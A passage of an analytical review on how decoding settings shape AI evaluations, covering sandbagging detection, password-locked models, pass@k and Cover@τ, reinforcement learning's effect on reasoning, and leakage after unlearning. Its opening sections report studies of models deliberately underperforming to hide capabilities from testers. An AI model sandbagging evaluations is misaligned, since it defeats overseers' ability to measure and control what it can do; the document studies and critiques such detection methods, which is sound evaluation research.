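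The order of the scores may also matter. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) simulated an agent that would lose its future rewards if its total danger score crossed a threshold. When the threshold was lenient, the agent took the most dangerous action for the first five to ten rounds and then often held back. The researchers built a statistical test to distinguish such sequences from incompetence, but they have tried it only in simulations, not on language models.

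### Hidden capabilities and repeated sampling

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as having a capability if it performs well with some prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability. The capability is hidden from a tester who doesn't know such a prompt. A password-locked model is an artificial example. It performs well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise performs like a much weaker model.

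The definition mentions prompts but not decoding. Greenblatt and colleagues scored every model on one greedy answer per problem and did not report how temperature or the number of samples affected the scores. They did notice that greedy decoding can expose an ability when a locked model's output is almost random but slightly favours right answers. Greedy decoding will then pick those answers, even though single samples at T = 1 would score close to guessing.

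Repeated sampling could help to distinguish two ways of underperforming. A model might make right answers less likely, or it might make them so improbable that they practically never appear. The table compares these with a model that lacks the ability but has a 0.1% chance of a lucky answer. It is a calculation, not an experimental result:

| Samples per question | Right answers lowered to 2% | Right answers practically removed | No ability, 0.1% luck |
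|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 18% | 0% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0% | 63% |

At 100 samples, the lowered ability is easy to distinguish from luck. The method would fail on four-option questions, because a guesser gets 94% of them right at least once in ten samples. It also says nothing about purpose, since poor elicitation can make right answers rare too. (Unlearned facts can leak out in the same way.)

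The decoding settings could hide the leak. Suppose the right answer has 2% of the probability and a single wrong answer has the other 98%. At T = 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to about 0.04%, so 100 samples would include it only about 4% of the time. With top-p at 0.95, it never appears, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the model had removed it.

Greenblatt and colleagues' training experiments indirectly support the idea that occasional right answers matter. The experiments used reinforcement learning to reward the locked models' correct answers. This recovered much of the hidden ability on some tasks, but worked poorly when the models rarely produced a correct answer.

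### Noise in the weights and blind audits

Adding random noise to a model's weights changes its logits, so unlike a change of temperature, it can change which token greedy decoding selects. Tice and colleagues found that such noise could raise the scores of sandbagging models, while ordinary models mostly got worse. They compared each model's normal score with its best score over many noise levels and five random draws. Picking the best result can produce small gains by luck, so only a large improvement is good evidence of hidden ability.

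Detecting sandbagging is still difficult when testers don't know which models are underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on certain tests, and another team tried to identify which ones did. The testers classified one model correctly in the first phase, and two after being allowed to train the models. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, since guessing by coin flip would get one or none right 19% of the time.

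Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the benign models too, so an improvement did not show that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues point out that removing underperformance is easier than detecting it. A tester who only needs to know what a model can do may not need to determine whether it was sandbagging.

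### Does temperature change the verdict?

There is very little direct evidence that decoding settings change judgments about sandbagging. Gan and colleagues found that raising the temperature as high as 2 lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from about 90% to 75.6%, without any instruction to underperform. That drop of about 14 points is almost as large as the 16.3-point drop for Llama in Cacioli's follow-up. Temperature can't explain Llama's drop, because Cacioli used greedy decoding in both conditions, but a tester who used different temperatures in the two conditions could mistake the effect of temperature for sandbagging.

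Cacioli's follow-up also came closest to a direct test. Cacioli again instructed Llama to underperform, but this time sampled five answers to each question at T = 0.7 and used the most frequent one. The share of questions on which Llama chose the same letter before and after the options were rotated fell from 37.3% to 18.1%. The formal conclusion changed from "ambiguous" to "mechanism unclear", but E and F remained the two most common choices in both option orders.

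The preference for certain positions therefore persisted under sampling, but the classification of individual questions changed. On average, the most frequent answer made up only 47.4% of the five samples, so another five could easily have produced a different most frequent answer. The rerun also changed the temperature and the number of samples together and had no honest condition, so it cannot show whether the accuracy gap used to judge sandbagging would have been larger or smaller at T = 0.7.

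Cacioli planned that comparison for the first study, with both the honest and the underperforming condition at T = 0.7, but the paper gives no results for it. A fuller test would run both conditions at several temperatures, with many samples per question, and check whether the gap between them changes with temperature.

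## Capability: one attempt or many

Most benchmarks report how often a single attempt succeeds. This suits a user who will rely on one answer from the model. But someone who can check every attempt needs just one success, and a safety tester may want to know whether a model can ever write a working cyberattack. The same models can rank in opposite orders depending on whether they are scored on one attempt or many.

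### Pass@1, pass@k and how to estimate them

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@1 is p and its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark score is the average of these values over all problems.

Testers don't know p. They draw n outputs for each problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

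C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k outputs that contain only wrong answers. If there are fewer than k wrong outputs, every group contains a right one and the estimate is 1. With ten outputs, one of them right, and k = 5, the fraction is 126/252, so the estimate is 0.5.

Replacing p with c/n would give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, but this shortcut gives scores that are too low on average. The formula avoids this bias because any group of k independent outputs has probability (1 − p)ᵏ of being entirely wrong, so the share of groups that are entirely wrong also averages (1 − p)ᵏ. OpenAI researchers introduced the estimator in 2021 for tests of code generation, and leak@k, a score for unlearning, also uses it.

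### When the ranking reverses

Suppose a steady model always solves 60% of the problems in a benchmark and never solves the rest. An erratic model has a 0.05 probability of solving each problem on any given attempt.

| Attempts per problem | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 17 | 60% | 58% |
| 18 | 60% | 60.3% |
| 50 | 60% | 92% |
| 100 | 60% | 99.4% |

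The erratic model overtakes the other model at 18 attempts. It is the better choice for a programmer who has a reliable automatic test and can run 100 attempts, but a poor choice for anyone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Pass@k is calculated as if the user had a perfect checker, so it can greatly overstate the results a user would get without one.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

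The choice of k is central to a prominent dispute about training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This usually raises pass@1, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches the model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

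*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, and the programming and visual tests used other Qwen-based models. Every model ran at T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, and k, the number of attempts per problem, went up to 1,024 on some tests. The trained models led at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

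Their most detailed figures follow Qwen2.5-7B through training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. These scores are for 821 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH that were kept out of training.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
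| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model is behind by only about seven problems on Omni-MATH and is still ahead on MATH500. The loss becomes clear with longer training. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that base models consistently score higher at large k, but they do support the view that gains at pass@1 can come with losses at pass@256.

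Yue and colleagues also checked which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 at least once. A trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They concluded that the training sharpens existing abilities without adding new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise the curve at every k.

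Using the same decoding settings for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a solution depends on picking the less likely of two tokens. At T = 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, the decoder never picks that token if its probability at T = 1 is below about 15%. If training lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, pass@k for that solution drops to zero at every k, although the model would still pick that token one time in ten at T = 1 without truncation.

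Yue and colleagues partly addressed this. Because training makes a model's outputs less varied, they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so reduced variety explains only some of the loss. But if top-p was still 0.95, the temperature of 0.9 they used on one test would only lower the cut-off in the two-token example to about 7%. Repeating the comparison without truncation would be a better test.

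### Two replies from 2026

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report a form of training that raises pass@256. Each of three rounds has the same steps:

1. Draw 256 samples per problem to find the problems that the model solves rarely or never.
2. Train the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model.
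3. Run reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the average by 0.5 points, but its effect varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 by 24.4 points and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's on MATH500 by 18.2. Whether reinforcement learning extends or narrows the range of problems a model can solve seems to depend heavily on the model.

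The curriculum result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' earlier finding that learning from a stronger model extends this range. Cai and colleagues compared the base model, ordinary reinforcement learning and the full curriculum, so they can't tell how much the teacher's solutions would have achieved alone.

The curriculum study's training may also have appeared to add some ability that the model already had but the study's setup had failed to bring out. In that study, Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 12.2% before training and 33.3% after it. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, recorded 60.0% for Qwen3-8B on the same test with 1,024 samples at T = 0.6. The larger number of samples is unlikely to explain the gap, because the curriculum study's score before training rose only from 7.8% at 16 samples to 12.2% at 256. The prompts,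 length limits or model versions probably differed. The curriculum study reports its random seeds but not its temperature, which makes the difference harder to trace.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, tries to explain the losses and reports that they are concentrated in problems the base model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time. GRPO compares a group of attempts at each problem, eight in this study, and rewards those that do better than the group average. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups contain no success, so there is nothing to reward. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's outputs less varied, and the rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it.

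Zhou tested a remedy that keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems it failed in all eight trial attempts. Compared with ordinary training, this raised average pass@256 on Omni-MATH from 68.3% to 73.0%, and pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0%.

The explanation is plausible, but the data have problems. The pass@1 and pass@256 scores of the base model and one ordinary training run match those in Yue and colleagues' study to the last decimal. That would be surprising for a separate training run, so this study should not count as an independent replication. Its counts also conflict, because ordinary training loses an average of 654 problems in the rarely solved group but only 201 in all groups together.

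The models in this dispute have at most 32 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning adds to the strongest current models, which developers train on a much larger scale.

### Given enough tries, guessing succeeds

The main objection to pass@k at large k is that it rewards luck. On four-option questions, the extreme case mentioned earlier, a random guesser gets 94% right at least once in ten tries. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a single guess is much less likely to be right, but a random guesser would still get 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries and 64% in 1,024. The 64% is higher than the 60.0% for Qwen3-8B.

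Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, describe a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model scored 100%. They argue that such a score is weak evidence of reasoning.

Guessing can't explain the whole effect. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare successes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning. The researchers also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing a full set of tests.

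Correct guesses become more of a problem as the number of samples, k, grows. When Wu and colleagues increased k from 1,024 to 13,312 for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the model correctly answered problems it had not solved before. They had GPT-5 compare the model's reasoning with human solutions, and it rejected all the new correct answers as guesses.

### Cover@τ: how many problems, how reliably

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a reliability of at least τ. For N problems with success probabilities p₁ to p_N, it is

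G(τ) = (1 / N) × Σ 1[pᵢ ≥ τ]

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cover@0.8, for example, counts the problems that the model solves in at least 80% of attempts. Pass@k is the at-least-once reading of knowledge applied to problem solving, and Cover@τ is the frequency reading with an explicit threshold.

Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

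pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ G(τ) dτ

For a single problem with success probability p, G(τ) is 1 up to p and 0 above it, so the integral equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Averaging over problems gives the general result. At k = 1, every threshold has the same weight, and pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. At k = 256, 92% of the weight falls on thresholds below 1%. A pass@256 score therefore depends almost entirely on whether the model ever solves a problem, rather than how reliably it does so.

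In the two-model example, Cover@0.2 is 60% for the steady model and zero for the erratic one, which never solves any problem in more than 5% of its attempts. Dragoi and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real models. On a version of the probability problems that differed from the training data, the untrained model led at thresholds below 1%, but its score had fallen sharply by the 2.5% threshold. Its advantage at large k came from problems it solved in very few of its attempts.

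Cover@τ can also change the ranking of training methods. On an integration task, GRPO had the best pass@1, at 59.7%. It also solved the most problems with at least 20% reliability, at 66.0% compared with 62.0% for KL-Cov, a method designed to preserve variety. When the threshold was raised to 80% reliability, KL-Cov led GRPO by 56.3% to 48.7%.

Decoding settings still need to be reported with this measure because they can change the score. In question X from the discussion of knowledge, the right answer had a probability of 0.60 at T = 1 and 0.85 at T = 0.5, so it would pass an 80% threshold only at the lower temperature. Under greedy decoding, every success probability is 0 or 1, so all thresholds above zero give the same score. The threshold also has to exceed the success rate of guessing, because someone guessing among four options is right 25% of the time and would count as reliable at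 τ = 0.2.

### Do different temperatures solve different problems?

Even with more samples, a model may fail at one temperature to solve problems it could solve at another. Wu and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks at 13 temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 samples per problem at every temperature above zero. Counting problems solved at any temperature, rather than only at T = 0.6, raised the score by 7.3 points on average. For Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, the score rose from 60.0% to 73.3%, a gain of four problems out of 30.

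Some of that gain could come from having 12 times as many samples. The run with 13,312 samples at a single temperature controlled for this and produced no new valid solutions. This is good evidence that temperature matters for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, but Wu and colleagues describe the control only for that model and test.

Their case study is less convincing. One problem asks how many times sin(7π sin(5x)) equals zero between 0 and 2π. Qwen3-4B solved it in two of 1,024 samples at T = 0.7 and in none at T = 0.9. But a model with a success rate of two in 1,024 at both temperatures would fail all 1,024 samples about 14% of the time. To show that a problem is solvable at only one temperature, a tester would have to repeat the sampling at both.

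Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version with additional reinforcement learning. Both models solved 27 of the 30 problems on AIME 2025 when the researchers sampled Qwen3-4B at temperatures from 0 to 1.4 and Polaris-4B-Preview only at 1.4. On this test, sampling at several temperatures can therefore make up for the additional training, but it remains unclear whether the models would be equal if both were sampled that way.

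### Matching a trained model in one attempt

Other researchers change how they sample from a model to try to get the benefits of reinforcement learning without training. The best-known method is power sampling, which raises the probabilities of whole outputs to a power. Karan and Du report that base models using this method matched reinforcement-trained models on a single attempt, and sometimes outperformed them.

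Computing the sharpened probabilities exactly is infeasible because it would require summing over every possible output. Karan and Du's method starts with a draft, then repeatedly picks a position, regenerates the text from there, and keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on their probabilities. What a benchmark records as a single attempt can therefore include many discarded ones, and comparing it with one ordinary sample ignores the extra computation.

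Newer versions are much faster. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) regenerates text mainly from points where the model is uncertain. The method was up to 12.6 times faster than the original and scored 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many candidates in parallel and matched or beat the original method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

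*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) found smaller benefits when it applied the original method, with 16 blocks of text and ten regeneration steps per block, to three base models. Power sampling raised pass@1 on MATH500 by 2.35 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling, but brought no consistent gain on the harder AIME problems. Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 9.6% to 13.8% on AIME 2025, but plain greedy decoding scored 13.3%. The reinforcement-trained models stayed about 5 to 14 points ahead of power sampling. Better sampling can recover part of the gain from training, but it doesn't recover all of it for these newer models and harder problems.

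### Temperature and ordinary scores: the 2024 studies

Most testers report average accuracy, and two studies from 2024 still influence advice on what temperature to use when measuring it. Those studies tested models that developers have since replaced, so their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten attempts at each question. They found that changing the temperature between T = 0 and T = 1 had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. They also tested GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question exam and found the same overall result (p = 0.403), although two of the exam's ten subject areas showed significant differences. Above T = 1, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly, reaching zero at around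 T = 1.6.

The statistical test may have missed small effects. It treated the results at each temperature as if they came from separate sets of questions, so the large differences between easy and hard questions counted as noise. Comparing results for the same question across temperatures would have been more sensitive. Most of the models did slightly worse as the temperature rose.

Wu and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure. It was also almost the same at every temperature in their own tests, because easy problems dominate the average. Results differed by temperature on hard problems that the model solved only a few times in 1,024 attempts. Those few successes barely change the average but can decide pass@1,024. Renze and Guven's finding can therefore be right about pass@1 and still be a poor guide to what a model can do with many attempts.

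*The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared greedy decoding with the average of 16 to 128 samples at T = 1. Greedy decoding did better on most benchmarks, often by a wide margin in programming. The main exception was AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to fairly simple open-ended requests.

| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Average sample, T = 1 |
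|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, HumanEval (programming) | 89.6 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, HumanEval | 58.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux (multiple choice) | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | 26.8 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard (technical requests) | 23.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, Arena-Hard | 23.7 | 16.1 |

On Arena-Hard, Qwen2-7B narrowly beats Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding, but Llama-3-8B is ahead with sampling. The 2024 studies mostly agree where they overlap, since Song and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores changed much less than programming scores.

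Greedy decoding can also produce a correct answer by luck, as an example from Song and colleagues shows. Manny pays $60 for ten karate classes, and his parents won't sign him up again if the classes he attends cost more than $10 each. He has to attend six, so he can miss four. Song and colleagues present this as a success for greedy decoding, because Qwen2-7B's greedy answer was four while 89% of its samples were wrong. But in the greedy answer, the model calculated a price of $6 per class and subtracted it from $10 to get four classes. That reasoning makes no sense, even though the number is right. So a correct greedy answer, like one success in 1,024 attempts, may be luck and doesn't prove ability.

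### Temperature and ordinary scores: newer models

Results from *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the strongest models are the least sensitive to temperature within the usual range. The benchmark had three Gemini 3 models write programs that build 3D objects, at five temperatures from 0 to 2. With text prompts, 69.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's programs ran successfully at T = 0, 68.4% at 0.7 and 69.3% at 1. Gemini 3 Flash was similarly stable up to T = 1. The small Flash Lite model did best at 0.7, and with image prompts its success rate was about 17 points lower at T = 2, the worst setting for every model.

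Temperature can change a model's behavior even when its scores stay stable. With text prompts, Flash Lite used about 4,000 tokens of reasoning per object at T = 0.7 and about 63,000 at T = 0. The extra reasoning at T = 0 raised the cost of a full test from $2.47 to $20.34. *StepBench* (2026), a test of practical procedures, found that Gemini 3 Flash's main scores differed by at most 1.5 points between T = 0 and T = 1. But in a task on putting steps in order, the grading program could not read 440 answers at T = 0, compared with 57 at T = 1.

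The choice of decoding setting also made little difference in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026), which measured how much a chain of thought improves on a direct answer for five open models on MATH500. Switching from greedy decoding to T = 0.7 changed the average gain by −0.2 points under one definition of a direct answer and −0.7 under another, and both confidence intervals included zero.

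Smaller differences between models can still depend on temperature. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at 12 temperatures from 0 to 1. Two Gemma 4 models hardly changed. When the other four answered without reasoning first, they got worse as the temperature rose, and ministral-3 fell from 54% to 42%. A tester who used T = 1 for all six would underestimate some but not others.

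Greedy decoding often hurts small or compressed reasoning models, because they can get stuck repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. Developers commonly recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 partly for this reason, as *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) explains. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that moving a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and cut the share of outputs with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%. Accuracy for a compressed Qwen3-8B stayed at 16% to 17%, since almost all its outputs looped or hit the length limit at both settings.

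Such loops can also distort judgments about training. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.7% with greedy decoding and 73.3% at T = 0.6. Reinforcement learning then appeared to improve it by 1.0 to 5.5 points. When both versions had to answer once they reached the length limit, the difference shrank to between −0.9 and +1.5 points, so most of the apparent gain in mathematical ability came from finishing within that limit.

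## Forgetting and memorization: what greedy tests miss

Unlearning is training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private details, copyrighted text or dangerous biology. Developers use it because retraining the whole model without the unwanted data would cost too much. A model has memorized a passage when training on it has made the passage so probable that the model can reproduce it. Claims about unlearning and memorization both concern what a model can still produce, so one greedy output without the answer is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

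### The worst of k samples

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, propose judging unlearning by the most revealing of k sampled answers. Each answer gets a score S between 0 and 1 for how much of the forgotten information it reveals, and

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)]

If the scores are all-or-nothing, leak@k is pass@k for the forgotten answer. Graded scores are harder to interpret. Suppose 1% of samples reveal the whole answer, 20% reveal half of it and the rest none. Leak@10 is then 0.50, although the chance of seeing the whole answer in ten samples is only about 10%.

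The study used three benchmarks:

- TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. A small Llama model (1 billion parameters) learned them all and then had to forget 20 of the authors. An answer counts as a leak if the correct answer follows from it.
- MUSE-News has 100 questions about BBC news stories that a Llama-2-7B model had to forget. The score is the share of the expected words that appear in the output.
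- WMDP has multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, which Zephyr-7B had to forget.

Most of the unlearning methods lower the probability of the unwanted answers while training the model to keep the rest of its knowledge. GradDiff does this directly. NPO penalises the model for giving those answers more probability than a reference model does, and SimNPO and BLUR-NPO are variants of NPO. RMU instead pushes the model's activations on the unwanted topic in a random direction. For each question, the researchers sampled 200 answers at various temperatures and top-p values and estimated leak@k for k up to 128.

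One MUSE-News question is about which number will replace 666 on a Polish bus route to the town of Hel. The answer is 669. After unlearning with NPO, the model's greedy output was an irrelevant fragment about debris, but at least one of 64 samples at T = 0.2 began with 669. The BLUR-NPO model also gave the number.

The low temperature makes this more striking, because at T = 0.2 the decoder raises probabilities to the fifth power before rescaling. A token half as probable as the most likely token at T = 1 becomes only 1/32 as probable. It would probably still appear at least once in 64 samples, but a token with a tenth of the top token's probability almost certainly would not. If 669 was in the model's distribution at all, it was probably a close runner-up.

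### Compared with a model that never saw the data

The bus route is a weaker example than it first appears, because a model retrained without the articles to be forgotten also gave 669 in one of its 64 samples. That number is a plausible guess at a replacement for 666. The retrained model also produced the right answers to questions about stolen data (100 gigabytes) and job cuts at Vodafone (11,000), perhaps by guessing or from related articles that remained in its training data.

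The same problem affects the overall scores. These are the TOFU results at T = 1 without truncation:

| Model | Leak@1 | Leak@16 | Leak@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| Retrained without the data | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 28.8% | 60.2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
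| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting. The table supports this for GradDiff and NPO, which both leak more than the retrained model at every k. But BLUR-NPO and LoUK, another existing method, leak less than the retrained model, which has nothing to forget. Their rising scores show that 128 attempts often include a right answer, which also happens with a model that never learned the material.

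RULE, the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples from the model during training and adds any leaked answers to the material it must forget. Its 4.1% is far below the retrained model's 62.2%. A model that gives the right answers so much less often than one that never learned them has probably learned to avoid those answers, or specific answers altogether. A developer may want this avoidance for private data, but it isn't the same as never having learned the answers.

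The ranking of the methods mostly held across temperatures, top-p values and sample counts, and mostly matched the greedy ranking. In the table, only LoUK and BLUR-NPO swap places, at k = 128. A developer could therefore often rely on greedy tests to choose between methods, but not to promise that a model won't reveal the information, because the same NPO model reveals about a fifth of the answers in one attempt and three quarters in 128.

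Average leakage does not reveal this. For NPO, it was 19.0% with greedy decoding and 20.5% with sampling at T = 1. The average barely changed because questions that had not leaked under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%. Sampling doubled the retrained model's average, from 8.3% to 16.8%. As a result, BLUR-NPO leaked slightly more than the retrained model under greedy decoding (9.5% against 8.3%) but clearly less under sampling (11.1% against 16.8%). A tester checking whether BLUR-NPO had reduced leakage to the retrained model's level would reach opposite conclusions under the two decoding methods.

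### Truncation can hide a leak

On TOFU, top-p mattered more than temperature. Leakage rose with k at T = 0.2 when top-p was 1, but stayed nearly constant at T = 1 when top-p was 0.2. A top-p of 0.2 keeps only the most likely token whenever that token's probability is at least 20%, so most draws are effectively greedy. A report that a model leaked nothing in 128 samples at T = 1 would mean little without the top-p value.

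On WMDP, the NPO model scored 26% for every k and every setting. Random guessing would have raised the score quickly as k grew, so the model must have chosen the same option for each question nearly every time. When the researchers added an "I don't know" option, the model chose it over 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. The lack of leakage came from damage to the model's ability to answer. RMU leaked more as k grew, in both multiple-choice and free-form answers. The free-form result is better evidence because a correct free-form answer is much harder to guess.

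### How one token can release the rest

Unlearning can hide an answer from greedy decoding by making only its first token unlikely. Suppose a secret has six tokens, and training lowers the first one's probability to 1% but leaves each of the others at 95%, given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding never produces the secret because it always picks a more likely first token. A sample at T = 1 produces the whole secret 0.77% of the time, so 100 samples have about a 54% chance of including it at least once.

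Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for this pattern in 500 samples per question. One question was about the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, and two of its 500 samples gave the correct answer, £45.50. In those two samples, the digit 4 had a probability of 0.18 after the pound sign, while the final 0 had a probability of 0.86 after "£45.5".

The increase fits the mechanism, but part of it is unrelated to memory, because almost any model would predict a 0 after "£45.5". Names and phone numbers would be a better test, since their later parts are harder to predict from general knowledge. The leak was also rare, appearing in two of 500 samples. At that rate, 64 samples would give a tester about a 23% chance of seeing it.

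### An earlier approach: bounding the next sample

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, argued that greedy tests falsely indicate successful unlearning. Their method samples n answers to a question, scores each for leakage and computes statistics with guarantees, including an upper limit on the probability that the next sample leaks. Another score, meant for development, adds twice the standard deviation to the average leakage, so that rare but severe leaks count for more than they would in the average alone.

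Reisizadeh and colleagues object that this approach measures leakage per sample and averages it, without tracking how the risk grows over repeated attempts. This criticism is fair to the average but less fair to the upper limit, which a tester can easily convert into a risk over many attempts. If none of 200 samples leaks, the 95% upper limit on the leak probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5% per sample. Over 128 further attempts, a 1.5% risk per sample becomes an 85% risk of at least one leak. Finding no leaks in 200 samples therefore rules out frequent leaks, but gives little assurance that the model won't leak to someone who can ask as often as they like.

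As a remedy, Scholten and colleagues also proposed training the model to give less varied answers to questions about the forgotten material. This didn't help in the later TOFU comparison, where adding it to NPO gave a leak@128 of 76.4%, against 74.5% for NPO alone.

### Information that no sample would show

Sampling can only reveal information that affects the logits. A model's last layer turns the hidden state, an internal list of numbers, into one logit per token. If a change in the hidden state adds the same amount to every logit, the probabilities after softmax stay the same. The hidden state could therefore contain a forgotten fact that no temperature, top-p value or number of samples would reveal.

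Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* and looked for such information in unlearned models. They trained a probe at each layer to generate answers from the hidden states, using 80% of the forgotten questions, and tested the probes on the rest. One question was what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model 2000, but probes near the last layer gave the correct year, 2005, for both. *Inside-Out* found similar hidden knowledge in ordinary models.

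On MUSE-News, the unlearning method NPO reduced the overlap between the model's continuations and the real text of articles it was meant to forget from 56.3 to 0.3 on a 100-point scale. Probes still recovered a significant amount of the text. After 75 steps of further training on a small part of the same material, the overlap rose to 41.5.

These results show that information can still be recoverable from a model whose output looks clean. They are weaker evidence that the model contains information sampling can't recover, because the same NPO model still had a leak@64 score of 90.9 on questions about the articles, compared with 96.4 before unlearning. Its outputs looked clean only when the test used a single continuation. As with *Inside-Out*, the probe may also have learned to guess. Training the same probe on a model that never saw the articles would be the natural control.

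The study's own method, PARS, penalises a model during training if a probe can recover the answers. The paper's results list leakage of 13.0% for single answers and 73.7% over 64 samples. This is lower than for the other methods but far from the perfect forgetting on TOFU that the introduction claims.

### One token in second place

Research on memorization changed its method in the same way. The usual test, discoverable extraction, gives a model the first part of a training passage, often 50 tokens, and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no result with two numbers, n and p. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if the probability that at least one of n independent samples matches the continuation exactly (its pass@n) is at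 least p. A tester can calculate the single-sample probability without drawing any samples, by feeding the model the real passage and multiplying the probabilities of the continuation's tokens under the chosen decoding settings.

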